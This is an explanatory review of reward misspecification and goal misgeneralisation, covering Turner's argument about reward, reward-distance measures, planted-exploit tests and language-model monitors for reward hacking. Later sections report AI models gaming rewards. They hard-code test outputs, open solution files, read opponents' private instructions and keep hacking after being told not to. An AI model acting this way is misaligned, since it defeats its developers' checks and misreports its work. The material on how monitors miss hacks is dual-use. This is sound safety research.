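When p is between 0.3 and 0.7, the robot should vacuum in both places, although this is not the best plan under either rule. If it can also observe its reward each time it vacuums, it can start at the door and go to the window only if it got no reward at the door. At p = 0.5, this raises the expected reward from 4 to 5.5.

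Training does not push a standard learning algorithm toward either of these cautious plans, because vacuuming once by the window was always enough. Whether the network learns "go to the window" or "go to the dirt" depends on its inductive biases. A network that learned "go to the window" earns −3 in the new room under the designer's actual reward.

#### Policies that can't recover from a mistake

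Ghosh and colleagues studied a similar failure using pictures of clothing. The agent guesses what a picture shows. A correct guess ends the episode, and a wrong one subtracts 1 from its return and lets it guess again. An agent trained with DQN, a standard algorithm, learned to give one fixed answer to each picture. This worked for the training pictures, where the answer was right, but when the agent got a new picture wrong, it repeated that answer until the episode ended.

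Suppose an agent guesses a label until it is right, up to 100 times, and loses a point for each wrong guess. It should give one label a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2. Repeating the likelier label loses 20 points on average, while switching after a mistake loses only 0.2. An agent without memory does best by guessing at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.8 and 0.2, or two thirds and one third. It then loses about 0.8 points on average. Adding a standard amount of randomness to every policy doesn't solve the problem in general, because the right amount depends on how unsure the agent should be.

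Their practical method, LEEP, trains several policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises each for disagreeing with a combination of them all. With four policies and 200 training levels per game, it did better on new levels than PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, in three of four video games and about as well in the fourth. In a maze game with only 50 training levels, PPO did worse on new levels after training than the random policy it started from, while LEEP avoided this. However, the new levels came from the same generator as the training levels. If every training level has the coin at the end, all the policies can agree on moving right rather than on getting the coin.

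### Does reward become the agent's goal?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), Alex Turner argues that we should not generally expect trained agents to want reward, though people often describe them that way. If they did want it, a clever enough agent would seize the button that delivers it. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward.

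His argument starts from what the learning algorithm does with the number. In REINFORCE, a simple algorithm of the kind he discusses, the change to the policy's parameters after taking action a is

Δθ = α × G × ∇ log π(a | h)

Here h is what the agent has seen so far, π(a | h) is the probability that the policy gives to action a, and α is the learning rate. The last factor is the direction in which the parameters must move to make action a more likely, and the return G determines how far they move. The policy never needs to receive G as an input.

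If a person presses a reward button whenever an agent puts rubbish in a bin, the resulting updates strengthen whatever in the network recognises rubbish and moves it to the bin. In Turner's phrase, "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". If the agent later works out that the button produces the updates, nothing in its training has made it inclined to press the button. It may even have a reason not to, since the updates from pressing it would make the agent care less about rubbish.

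He has since narrowed the essay's claims. He originally claimed that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it. He later said that this isn't true in general and wrote instead that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. He also limited the argument to *model-free* policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy from experience without planning in a model of the environment.

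#### Objections

Some theorems guarantee that a learning method will find the policy with the highest return. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of state values and repeatedly updates each one from the values of the states that can follow. A large reward in a distant state eventually raises the value of every state on the way there. If pressing the button gives the highest return, an agent following the final policy will press it. Turner replies that by the same reasoning, a person's brain would force them to cross the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug. The theorems require the agent to try everything often enough, and an agent that did this in the real world would soon destroy itself.

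That reply is weaker for agents that train in simulators, where a fatal action only ends the episode. In the experiments by Opryshko and colleagues, for instance, the ordinary algorithm found the hidden button and learned to use it. Turner accepts that an agent that presses its reward button early in training will become more likely to press it again, and he advises designers to keep the button out of the agent's reach until the agent can foresee the consequences. So the theorems matter when an agent finds the button while exploring. Even then, they cover only the agent's behavior in the situations it trained on. The CoinRun agent was very good at its training levels, but that did not determine what it would do when the coin moved.

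In a second objection, a reader commenting on the essay agrees that learned policies probably don't purely optimise anything, but points out that gradient descent is used to find policies that achieve a lot of reward. Turner replies that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the agent gets reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object, training equally favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red objects.

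This answer works only if the same object or activity accompanies the reward throughout training. If an agent trains on thousands of tasks that each reward something different, none does, but finding out what is being rewarded and doing it works in every task. Turner acknowledges that a broad range of tasks might strengthen reward-directed thinking more than any habit specific to one task, though he notes that the training also selects for doing the rewarded activities. He also says he had not analysed what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model, which may already have a concept of reward.

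Most people don't arrange their lives around stimulating their brains' reward systems, and Turner takes this as evidence that training an agent with reward need not make reward its main goal. But he also thinks most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure, which suggests that they do value reward. He expects capable agents to value reward to some extent, but less than other things.

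#### What evidence would separate the views?

The CoinRun result is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent that wanted reward above all, but believed that reaching the end of the level brought reward, would also have run past the coin. A better test separates reward from the familiar task and makes sure that the agent knows which actions lead to reward and which complete the task. If the agent then switches to a rewarded activity that was never rewarded in training, it behaves like a reward optimizer. If it keeps doing the old task, it has learned something narrower. The agent's parameters must stay fixed during the test, since otherwise the new rewards could train the new behaviour. Testing agents with different training histories also helps, because the breadth of training is one of the main points in dispute.

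The sphere-visiting agent comes closer to such a test. It kept following the bot even though it could observe its reward falling, which is evidence against reward being its goal. But it had trained on one kind of task with a reliable expert, so its behaviour is weak evidence about an agent that has had to work out which actions bring reward in thousands of different tasks.

Brown and Young trained 96 of their 108 agents in two stages, first to reach one object and then another. They then offered each agent pairs of objects, including shapes and a colour it had never met in training. They gave every object a single score for each agent, and in 89.73% of the pairs held back for testing, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. After the second stage, agents still had some preference for features of the first-stage goal, even when those features no longer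 had anything to do with the reward. If both goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature, so reversing the stages could change its final preferences. These results fit the view that rewards build up dispositions over time better than the view that an agent adopts its latest reward as its goal. Brown and Young didn't test whether an agent would choose reward for its own sake.

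### Training on the levels that separate the goals

On either view, a designer can try to make the intended goal the only one that works in training, but a few examples that distinguish it from other goals may not be enough. Shah and colleagues built a gridworld in which an agent collected apples and used shields against monsters, and only apples earned reward. Agents trained on 25-step episodes saw some evidence that shields were worthless in themselves, but monsters were almost always around. In longer episodes, these agents kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone.

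*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy goal does badly by the intended goal. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and a policy that pursues the proxy goal gets 1 in ordinary levels and 0 in distinguishing ones. If 1% of training levels are distinguishing, it averages 0.99. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible average could produce this policy, which would get 0 if every level were distinguishing. The paper's first theorem shows that, in general, a policy that pursues the proxy goal can count as nearly optimal if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates.

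Their remedy, *minimax-regret* training, looks for the policy whose largest regret in any level is as small as possible:

π\* = argmin over π of max over levels θ of [V\*(θ) − V(π, θ)]

Regret here is V\*(θ), the best possible return in level θ, minus V(π, θ), the return policy π earns there. An adversary picks the levels with the most regret for the agent to train on. In the example, the wrong-goal policy has a regret of 1 in any distinguishing level, however rare such levels are, so the adversary keeps choosing them until the agent learns the intended goal. By the second theorem, a policy whose maximum regret is within ε of the smallest possible also earns within ε of the best return under any mixture of the levels.

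The experiments used three gridworlds. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner of a maze, and in the second the cheese is usually on a dish. The third has keys and chests. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the agents on distinguishing levels. Ordinary training on a fixed mixture reliably produced the intended goal only when the share reached about 10% in the corner and chest tasks and 1% in the dish task. Moving the coin in 2% of levels, which helped so much in CoinRun, would therefore not work as well in every task.

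They tried two adversaries. One stores the levels where the agent's regret has been highest and returns to them, and the other also makes small random edits to these levels. In the corner task, every version succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some succeeded with fewer. When the editing adversary could calculate the best possible return exactly, it succeeded in all three tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one level in 100,000.

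A designer usually can't do that calculation and instead uses the highest return the agent has achieved in a level. In the chest task, this estimate was often too low because the agent seldom did well in levels with few chests. With this estimate, the editing adversary did worse than ordinary training. If there are no distinguishing levels, an adversary can succeed only if its edits can create some. The method also depends on the reward being correct in the rare levels it selects. If the reward is wrong there, the adversary gives the agent more practice at pursuing the wrong goal.

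Hidden state weakens the guarantee as well. The main theorem assumes that the policy observes which level it is in. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a modified version for partial observability, which allows for the regret that no single policy can avoid. For the robot that can't see under the carpet, cleaning a room that was already clean has a regret of 3, and declaring a dirty room done has a regret of 7. To minimize the larger of the two average regrets, the robot cleans with probability 0.7, which gives 2.1 in either case. It cleans this often however rare dirt is, so with dirt under one carpet in five, it earns 7.3 on average, less than the 8 it would earn by never cleaning.

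If no available training level separates the goals, someone has to supply the missing information another way. Armstrong and colleagues let their CoinRun agent explore 50 levels with moved coins, without any reward. Their company's proprietary algorithm then produced two candidate rewards that fitted the original data, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the end of the level. A person can choose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels. Without the person's choice, it maximised the average of the two rewards and got the coin in 65.42%. The comparison did not include an agent trained with real rewards for moved coins, so it is unclear how many of the remaining misses came from a lack of skill.

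## How can a wrong reward be found by testing the reward or the agent?

A designer trains on a proxy because she cannot compute the intended reward everywhere, so any test of the proxy must use more limited information. She may be able to compute the intended reward in a simulator but not in the real world, or for a hundred episodes but not for a million. Or she may have only a policy that she trusts to behave acceptably.

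### What happened as agents grew more capable

In a simulator, the programmer can write both the intended reward and a proxy for it, then see when an agent's scores on the two diverge. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested nine proxy rewards in four environments. The agents drove some of the cars on a busy road, set social-distancing rules in a pandemic, gave insulin to a patient with diabetes, or flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers trained the agents on the proxy and also scored them on the intended reward. They mainly varied the size of the agent's neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment.

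| Environment | What was wrong with the proxy | Did larger networks lower the intended reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes, suddenly |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No |
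| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | A penalty for shooting | No |
| Glucose | Health risk in place of the patient's costs | Yes, gradually |

With average speed as the proxy, smaller networks learned to merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the ramp. The many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose. But the average commute became much longer because the cars on the ramp never arrived. Nothing in the results for smaller networks pointed to this change. Pan and colleagues call such jumps *phase transitions* and conclude that extending a visible trend isn't enough to predict reward hacking.

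The glucose environment is a less convincing case. Larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, so they did worse only because the researchers had chosen cost as the intended reward, when many designers would choose health.

Giving the pandemic agent more test results, and so a clearer picture of infections, didn't help either. Its proxy reward stayed about the same and its intended reward fell slightly. The two rewards were positively correlated in most of the cases with reward hacking, so checking their correlation would not have exposed the problem. This fits the earlier result that correlation under a reference policy is a poor guide to behaviour that policy seldom shows.

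#### Detecting bad policies without the intended reward

Pan and colleagues then tested whether a program could detect bad policies by comparing them with a trusted one, usually a smaller network with acceptable results. The program runs the unknown policy and repeatedly compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each action in the same situation. Larger gaps produce a higher anomaly score. The table gives the chance that a bad policy scores higher than an acceptable one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Two detectors average the gap over an episode, one using Jensen–Shannon distance and the other Hellinger distance. The third uses the range of the Hellinger gap within an episode.

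| Task | Policies (bad) | Average, Jensen–Shannon | Average, Hellinger | Range, Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured in one place | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed for commuting time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

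Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task, and a designer who doesn't know what is wrong with her reward can't tell which detector to use. The samples are also small. In the first row, 7 bad and 3 acceptable policies make 21 pairs, so 81.0% means the detector ordered 17 pairs correctly.

Because these detectors compare actions, they can work even if nobody sees the hidden part of the state. A robot that sweeps dirt towards the carpet acts differently from a trusted robot that vacuums it up, even if nobody looks under the carpet. But a detector would be just as likely to flag a better way of vacuuming, and it would miss any fault that the trusted policy shares. If designers trained the agent to avoid being flagged, the agent might learn to exploit the detector's errors.

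Since then, much of the evidence has come from language models. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) reviews reports from many of the major developers and from outside evaluators. One evaluator, METR, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model hacked the reward in 30% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made programs return the values a test expected instead of solving the problem. In 2026, Wang and colleagues showed that hacking alone could sometimes achieve near-perfect scores on prominent benchmarks. Investigators have mostly found such cases by reading records afterwards. Curves like those that revealed the sudden drops in the simulators are hard to plot when no program can compute the intended reward.

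### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Testing a reward by training an agent on it takes a lot of computation, and the result can be misleading. The agent may do badly because of the learning algorithm, or do well because the situations the reward gets wrong didn't come up. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice.

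They propose comparing the reward functions themselves. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because some large differences have no effect on behaviour. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes nothing. Neither does *potential shaping*, the harmless way of rewarding progress that Ng and colleagues described in 1999. It gives each state s a number Φ(s) and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

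R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a long episode, the added terms cancel except for the one that depends on the starting state, which the agent can't affect.

Gleave and colleagues' distance, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), removes these differences first. For a reward that doesn't depend on the action, and with every transition weighted equally, the standard form is

C(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM

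where m(s) is the average reward for leaving state s and M is the average over all transitions. If ρ is the correlation between the standard forms of two rewards, the distance between them is √((1 − ρ) ÷ 2). It is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

#### A worked pair

Suppose a floor is either dirty or clean, the robot can leave it in either condition at each step, and γ is 0.8. The owner wants the floor clean at the end of every step. One possible proxy gives a reward of 1 whenever the robot cleans a dirty floor. Another gives 5 for cleaning a dirty floor and −5 for dirtying a clean one. Each cell below shows the reward, with its standard form in brackets.

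| Transition | Intended reward | Pays for cleaning | Pays for cleaning, charges for dirtying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty to dirty | 0 (−0.5) | 0 (−0.3) | 0 (−0.5) |
| Dirty to clean | 1 (0.5) | 1 (0.3) | 5 (0.5) |
| Clean to dirty | 0 (−0.5) | 0 (0.2) | −5 (−0.5) |
| Clean to clean | 1 (0.5) | 0 (−0.2) | 0 (0.5) |

For example, under the proxy that rewards only cleaning, the average reward is 0.5 for transitions that start with a dirty floor, 0 for those that start with a clean one, and 0.25 overall. The standard form for "dirty to clean" is therefore 1 + 0.8 × 0 − 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.3.

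The proxy that penalizes dirtying is the intended reward shaped by the potential Φ(clean) = 5 and Φ(dirty) = 0, so the two have the same standard form and the distance between them is 0. The other proxy has a correlation of only 0.20 with the intended reward, and a distance of 0.63. It should be far from the intended reward, because the robot gets the highest return from it by dirtying the floor and cleaning it again, for a discounted return of 2.78 instead of 1. Comparing the rewards before the conversion would have misled the designer, because the harmless proxy then has a correlation of 0.82 with the bad proxy and only 0.71 with the intended reward.

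#### What the guarantee requires

A small EPIC distance between a reward and the intended reward limits how much intended return an agent can lose by following the best policy for the first. This limit holds only if the transitions sampled for the comparison cover whatever the best policies for the two rewards do. Gleave and colleagues built a maze reward to exploit this weakness. It matches the intended reward except near one spot on the far side of a wall, where it is higher than at the real goal.

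With transitions from random movement, the bad reward's distance from the intended reward was only 0.017, a quarter of the distance for a reward learned from preferences. Yet an agent trained on the bad reward got an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.6 for the preference-based reward and −5.2 for the intended reward. With transitions from an expert, who goes straight to the goal, the bad reward's distance was 0.00005. Only a mixture of random and expert movement visited the spot often enough to reveal the problem, with a distance of 0.397.

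EPIC's wide coverage also has a drawback, because it includes transitions that can't occur. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward may be inaccurate for transitions unlike those it was trained on.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) compares rewards in a way that takes account of how the environment behaves. Suppose that cleaning works half the time and the episode then ends. A reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure has the same expected value as 0 for success and 10 for failure, so every policy has the same return under both. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) ignores such differences, as well as differences in shaping and scale. Its distance between two rewards is 0 if and only if they rank all policies the same way. A small distance guarantees a small worst-case loss, as a share of the range between the best and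 worst returns, and a large distance guarantees that some pair of policies has a large loss. EPIC gives neither guarantee in this sense.

In 49,152 comparisons of rewards in small random environments, a standard version of STARC had a correlation of 0.856 with the loss in intended return, against 0.778 for EPIC. Estimates from samples can be far off, though. In a simulated robot-arm task, the researchers estimated a distance of about 0.9 between a reward and a shaped version of itself, although the true distance is 0. The method still ranked the four tested rewards correctly, with the reversed reward furthest away at 1.7.

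Both methods need the intended reward, or a good stand-in, for each transition they compare. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that designers rarely have either outside benchmarks, and suggest grouping rewards learned by different methods, since agreement makes a reward more likely to be right. That doesn't help if the methods all make the same mistake. If every reward is learned from people watching the ceiling camera's pictures, all of them may score hidden dirt the same as a clean floor, and the distances between them will be small. Distances also can't reveal goal misgeneralisation, because they are calculated without examining the agent. In CoinRun, for example, the reward was correct, so its distance from the intended reward was 0.

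### What behaviour and preferences leave open

A designer who can't write down the intended reward might try to infer it from what people do or prefer. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much unlimited data of each kind could reveal about that reward. A reward is *partially identifiable* if different rewards would produce the same data.

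Perfect behaviour reveals little about the expert's reward. If cleaning always works and subtracts 3 from her reward, an expert who always cleans a dirty floor shows only that a clean floor is worth at least 3 to her. Watching her in a building where cleaning subtracts 5 could narrow the range, and combining data from several environments generally helps.

Noisy behaviour can reveal more about the reward than perfectly consistent behaviour, if the learning system knows the form of the noise. In the earlier model of a judge who sees everything, her error rate shows the size of a difference in return, whereas perfectly consistent choices would show only which return is higher. The earlier returns of 7, 4 and 0 and of 7, 5 and 0 would produce identical consistent choices between guaranteed outcomes, although they rank a gamble differently. Noisy comparisons of every possible fragment of behaviour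 leave only the rewards for impossible transitions unknown.

These results assume that the system has the right model of how people choose. Skalse reports experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model led to large errors in the inferred reward.

An ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can matter in another. When cleaning worked half the time, rewarding success and rewarding failure both gave an expected reward of 5. In a building where cleaning works 90% of the time, rewarding success gives 9 and rewarding failure gives 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the data leave this kind of ambiguity, a learned reward can fit the data perfectly and still give any expected reward to actions whose results have changed. The theorem assumes that the reward can depend on an action's outcome.

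All of this assumes that the state is observable. If the people supplying the data can't see part of it, their beliefs add the ambiguity that Lang and colleagues described for the graphics-card log.

### Environments that separate the goals

A designer can test an agent without identifying the reward completely, by finding a situation where two candidate goals would lead to different actions and putting the agent there. Moving the coin in CoinRun was a test of this kind.

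Sometimes a test needs to change how the agent's moves work rather than its goal. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards in a small gridworld. One favours a path through the middle row, and the other has a cliff below that row with a penalty of 4. If every move goes where the agent intends, the best route is the same for both, so a test would find no difference. If the agent can slip, the best policy for the cliff reward takes the top row, accepting a penalty of 1 to stay away from the edge. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, which indicates that a distinguishing test exists but not that the designer should make the floor slippery.

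The designer can test whether the cleaning robot is pursuing a clean floor or only a clean picture by spilling coffee grounds next to a carpet. Someone must then look under the carpet, because the picture is the same whether the robot removes the grounds or hides them there. The robot must also see the spill, since dirt it hasn't detected can't affect what it does.

A failed test doesn't show whether the reward or the learned goal was at fault, so the designer still has to score the behaviour with the training reward. A passed test rules out only the alternatives the designer thought of, and only in situations like the test.

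### Checking a few episodes thoroughly

A designer can find problems she didn't anticipate by taking a random sample of ordinary episodes and gathering full information about each one. For the cleaning robot, an inspector lifts the carpet in some rooms and compares the intended reward with the reward computed from the camera. Pan and colleagues note, however, that in uses such as traffic control, the intended reward may be available only sporadically or not at all.

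The sample has to be large enough to include rare failures. If a fraction f of episodes contains a hidden failure, the chance that n random checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the robot sweeps dirt under the carpet in 2% of rooms, checking 50 rooms gives a 64% chance of catching it, and checking 149 gives a 95% chance. If the designer checks 300 rooms and finds nothing, they can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. This may be enough for dirt, but it isn't enough for a failure that would be a disaster even once in 10,000 episodes.

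The calculation assumes that the robot can't tell which rooms the inspector will visit, and that the evidence is still there when she arrives. If a spill has soaked into the floorboards and dried, she won't find it even with full access to the room. Checks also can't find a failure that the inspector would misjudge even if she saw all the evidence.

A clean result applies only to the policy the designer checked. She needs a new sample after further training or with a larger network. In the traffic experiments, for example, checks on the smaller networks would not have predicted the sudden drops in the larger ones. She could check more of the episodes with high anomaly scores, but she would then have to correct for the uneven sampling when estimating the failure rate.

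Full information about transitions is easier to reuse. Because querying the intended reward takes a lot of resources, Gleave and colleagues suggest doing so a limited number of times to build a stand-in whose EPIC distance from it is at most ε. The distance between any new reward and the intended reward is then at most the new reward's distance from the stand-in plus ε. Establishing ε again requires a sample that covers the situations that matter.

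### Planting exploits

An agent may hack its reward in a way nobody checks for. Roth and colleagues avoid this problem by planting the exploits themselves. They start from TextArena, a collection of text-based games for language models, and add a simulated file system. The agent can use ordinary commands to list, open and, in some games, edit files. Every action passes through a program that records whether the agent uses one of the planted exploits.

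There are four kinds. In single-player games, a file may contain the solution, or the game's visible source code may have a bug. In Wordle, for example, the bug adds letters from the secret word to a guess that is too short. In two-player games, one file reveals the opponent's private instructions, and another lets the model insert text into what the opponent reads each turn.

The main comparison covers 12 models and 21 games. Each model played five sets of three games in each environment, keeping its memory within a set. A set counts as hacked if the model used an exploit at least once.

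| Exploit | Average rate | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the solution file | 12.7% | 0% (three models) | 56.3% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Using a bug | 34.8% | 8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 50% (Qwen3.6 Plus) |
| Reading the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% (five models) | 60.0% (GLM-5.1) |
| Inserting text for the opponent | 3.8% | 0% (seven models) | 31.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

Hacking rates, averaged over the four kinds of exploit, ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A model's rate for one exploit poorly predicted its rate for another. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro used bugs least and edited the opponent's text most. Skill at the games didn't explain the differences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.1 had the two highest win rates without hacking (58.3% and 56.9%), but Claude Sonnet 4.6 hacked in 9.5% of sets and GLM-5.1 in 25.9%.

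Further experiments with five of the models changed one condition at a time. Most models hacked more as the games became harder. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. Telling a model that it would be replaced if it lost had little effect, though the Claude and Gemini models hacked less. In runs of ten Wordle games with memory, a model that had hacked once almost always did so again.

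Roth and colleagues take this repetition as evidence that the hacks were deliberate, along with written reasoning that described the models' plans as cheating. The repetition is weaker evidence than the reasoning, because a model that found the file by chance would still have its location in memory.

Some of the flagged actions may not deserve to be called reward hacking. The standard instructions mention the model's access to the files without putting any off limits, and opening the solution file counts as a hack even if the model does nothing with it. There is little doubt about other cases, such as a game about dividing two dollars in which Gemini 3.1 Pro read that its opponent needed only 50 cents, then proposed keeping $1.50 for itself. The rates for models under an explicit ban are also easier to interpret than the averages in the table.

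Hidden state causes no difficulty for the checking program, because the designers planted the hidden files, but the program checks for nothing else. If the original game has a bug, a model can exploit it without triggering a flag, so Roth and colleagues advise against using the method on complex environments with existing bugs. Planted files also can't reveal whether the reward in the model's real work omits something important.

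A low rate can also mean that a model didn't find the exploit. When the instructions said where the Wordle solution was, Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 opened the file every time. When they had to look for the file, even in their own home directory, neither model opened it in any of 30 attempts at each level of difficulty.

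## How well do monitors that read an agent's actions detect reward hacking?

A program can reliably detect when an agent uses a planted exploit because the designers know where they put it. Catching any other hack requires reading what the agent did and deciding whether it was legitimate. The record of one run can exceed a million characters, so developers often give this job to a *monitor*, usually another language model.

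### What a monitor reads and returns

The record of a run, called a *trajectory* or transcript, contains the task, the agent's commands, the tools' output and the final answer. It may also include the reasoning the agent wrote before each command.

Monitors can catch more reward hacking when they can read an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) quotes results for Terminal-Wrench, a dataset of agents working in a computer terminal. When set to wrongly flag 5% of honest runs, language-model judges caught 62% of hacks with access to the agents' reasoning and 44% without it. The agents had instructions to hack, and another model had rewritten their reasoning to remove references to those instructions. In their check, Belenky and colleagues still found such references in about a third of the rewritten transcripts, so the comparison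 may not show how much ordinary reasoning would help.

Some monitors answer yes or no, and others list the suspicious commands. Many give a score, which leaves the designer to choose the threshold for an alarm. Three measures describe the alarms:

- **Recall** is the share of hacks that the monitor flags.
- **False-positive rate** is the share of honest runs that it flags.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged runs that really contain a hack.

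Raising the threshold generally lowers both recall and the false-positive rate. To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen hack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest run. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

### Why most alarms can be false

Recall and the false-positive rate describe the monitor, but precision also depends on how often agents hack. If a share p of runs contains a hack,

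precision = p × recall ÷ (p × recall + (1 − p) × false-positive rate)

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models as monitors on 5,021 examples, about half of them hacks. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite judged 93.4% of the examples correctly and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the examples that weren't hacks, which implies that it caught about 89% of the hacks. The table applies these rates to 10,000 runs.

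| Share of runs with a hack | Hacks caught | Honest runs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,450 | 110 | 98% |
| 1% | 89 | 218 | 29% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 220 | 4% |

When one run in a hundred contains a hack, more than two thirds of the alarms are false. The false-positive rate would have to be below 0.9% for most alarms to be correct.

The monitor is still useful if a person checks the runs it flags, since reading those 307 runs instead of all 10,000 would uncover 89 of the 100 hacks. Automatic penalties would be harder to justify, because they would fall on more honest runs than hacked ones. A second monitor with the same error rates could check the flagged runs and raise precision to about 94%, but only if the two monitors erred independently. Two language models may well misread the same transcript in the same way.

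### Detecting hacks in different kinds of work

RH-Detect combines examples from eleven public datasets. The main test uses 5,021 examples from six of them. Each example pairs a task with one response, which may be a short answer or a long series of tool calls. The monitor estimates the probability that the response is a hack, and an estimate of at least 50% counts as an alarm. The hacks range from padding a recommendation letter with superlatives to exploit a score that counts positive words, to replacing a program's tests with ones that always pass.

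The AUROC ranged from 0.817 for GPT-5 Nano, which flagged 35.3% of honest responses, to 0.962 for Qwen 3.5 Flash. The four strongest models that completed the full evaluation were 98–100% accurate on tampering with the reward code. They were only 54–72% accurate on interference with a test's environment, such as its time limit, but this category had at most 43 examples.

These four models were also 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two datasets of long tool use than on the rest, and their recall was about 25 to 28 points lower. GPT-5 Nano did better on the long tool-use datasets. Quan and colleagues warn that tool use may not be the cause of these differences, because the datasets also differ in tasks, length, kinds of hack and labelling methods.

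Their experiments also found that showing a monitor the agent's reasoning along with its actions did not always help. On a sample of 800 examples, removing the reasoning lowered Qwen 3.5 Flash's AUROC from 0.977 to 0.950 and left GPT-5 Nano's unchanged. On a larger set, removing the reasoning raised the AUROC of Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model, from 0.779 to 0.849. All three models did much worse when they saw only the reasoning.

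Training a monitor on known hacks improved detection on average, but not on every dataset. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on five of the six datasets and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. The average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but the score on one dataset fell from 0.869 to 0.729. Training on known hacks could therefore make a monitor worse at detecting a new kind.

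### Finding the commands that constitute the hack

When a monitor flags a run with hundreds of commands, it is more useful if it also shows the reviewer where to look. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduced HackBench to test whether monitors can locate hacks. Its 169 trajectories come from agents doing machine-learning research, such as training a model to reach the highest possible accuracy. Every trajectory contains at least one hack, such as writing a file of invented results or adding the test data to the training data. The monitor receives the whole transcript with numbered commands and must return the numbers of those that make up the hack.

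The median trajectory has 264 commands, and the median number of hacking commands is one. Only 41 trajectories contain hacks that the agents committed on their own. In early experiments, agents rarely hacked when their instructions forbade it, and they used only a few types of hacks. The researchers made the other 128 trajectories by having a model insert hacking commands into transcripts and edit the later output to match.

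Here precision is the share of flagged commands that belong to the hack, and recall is the share of hacking commands that the monitor flags. The main score combines them:

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a run contains one hacking command and the monitor flags it along with two legitimate ones, recall is 100%, precision is 33% and F₁ is 50%.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F₁ |
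|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7% | 72.6% | 64.9% |
| Muse Wonder | 67.9% | 65.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 68.6% | 53.0% |
| GLM-5.2 (lowest of eight) | 37.4% | 33.0% | 32.3% |

Each figure is an average over trajectories, which is why F₁ can be lower than both precision and recall. A monitor that picks the wrong command in a hacked run scores zero for that run, even though it could still alert a reviewer to it. Claude Opus 5's score of 64.9% therefore doesn't mean that it would miss a third of hacked runs. The benchmark contains no entirely honest runs, so the scores don't measure how often a monitor would raise an alarm about one.

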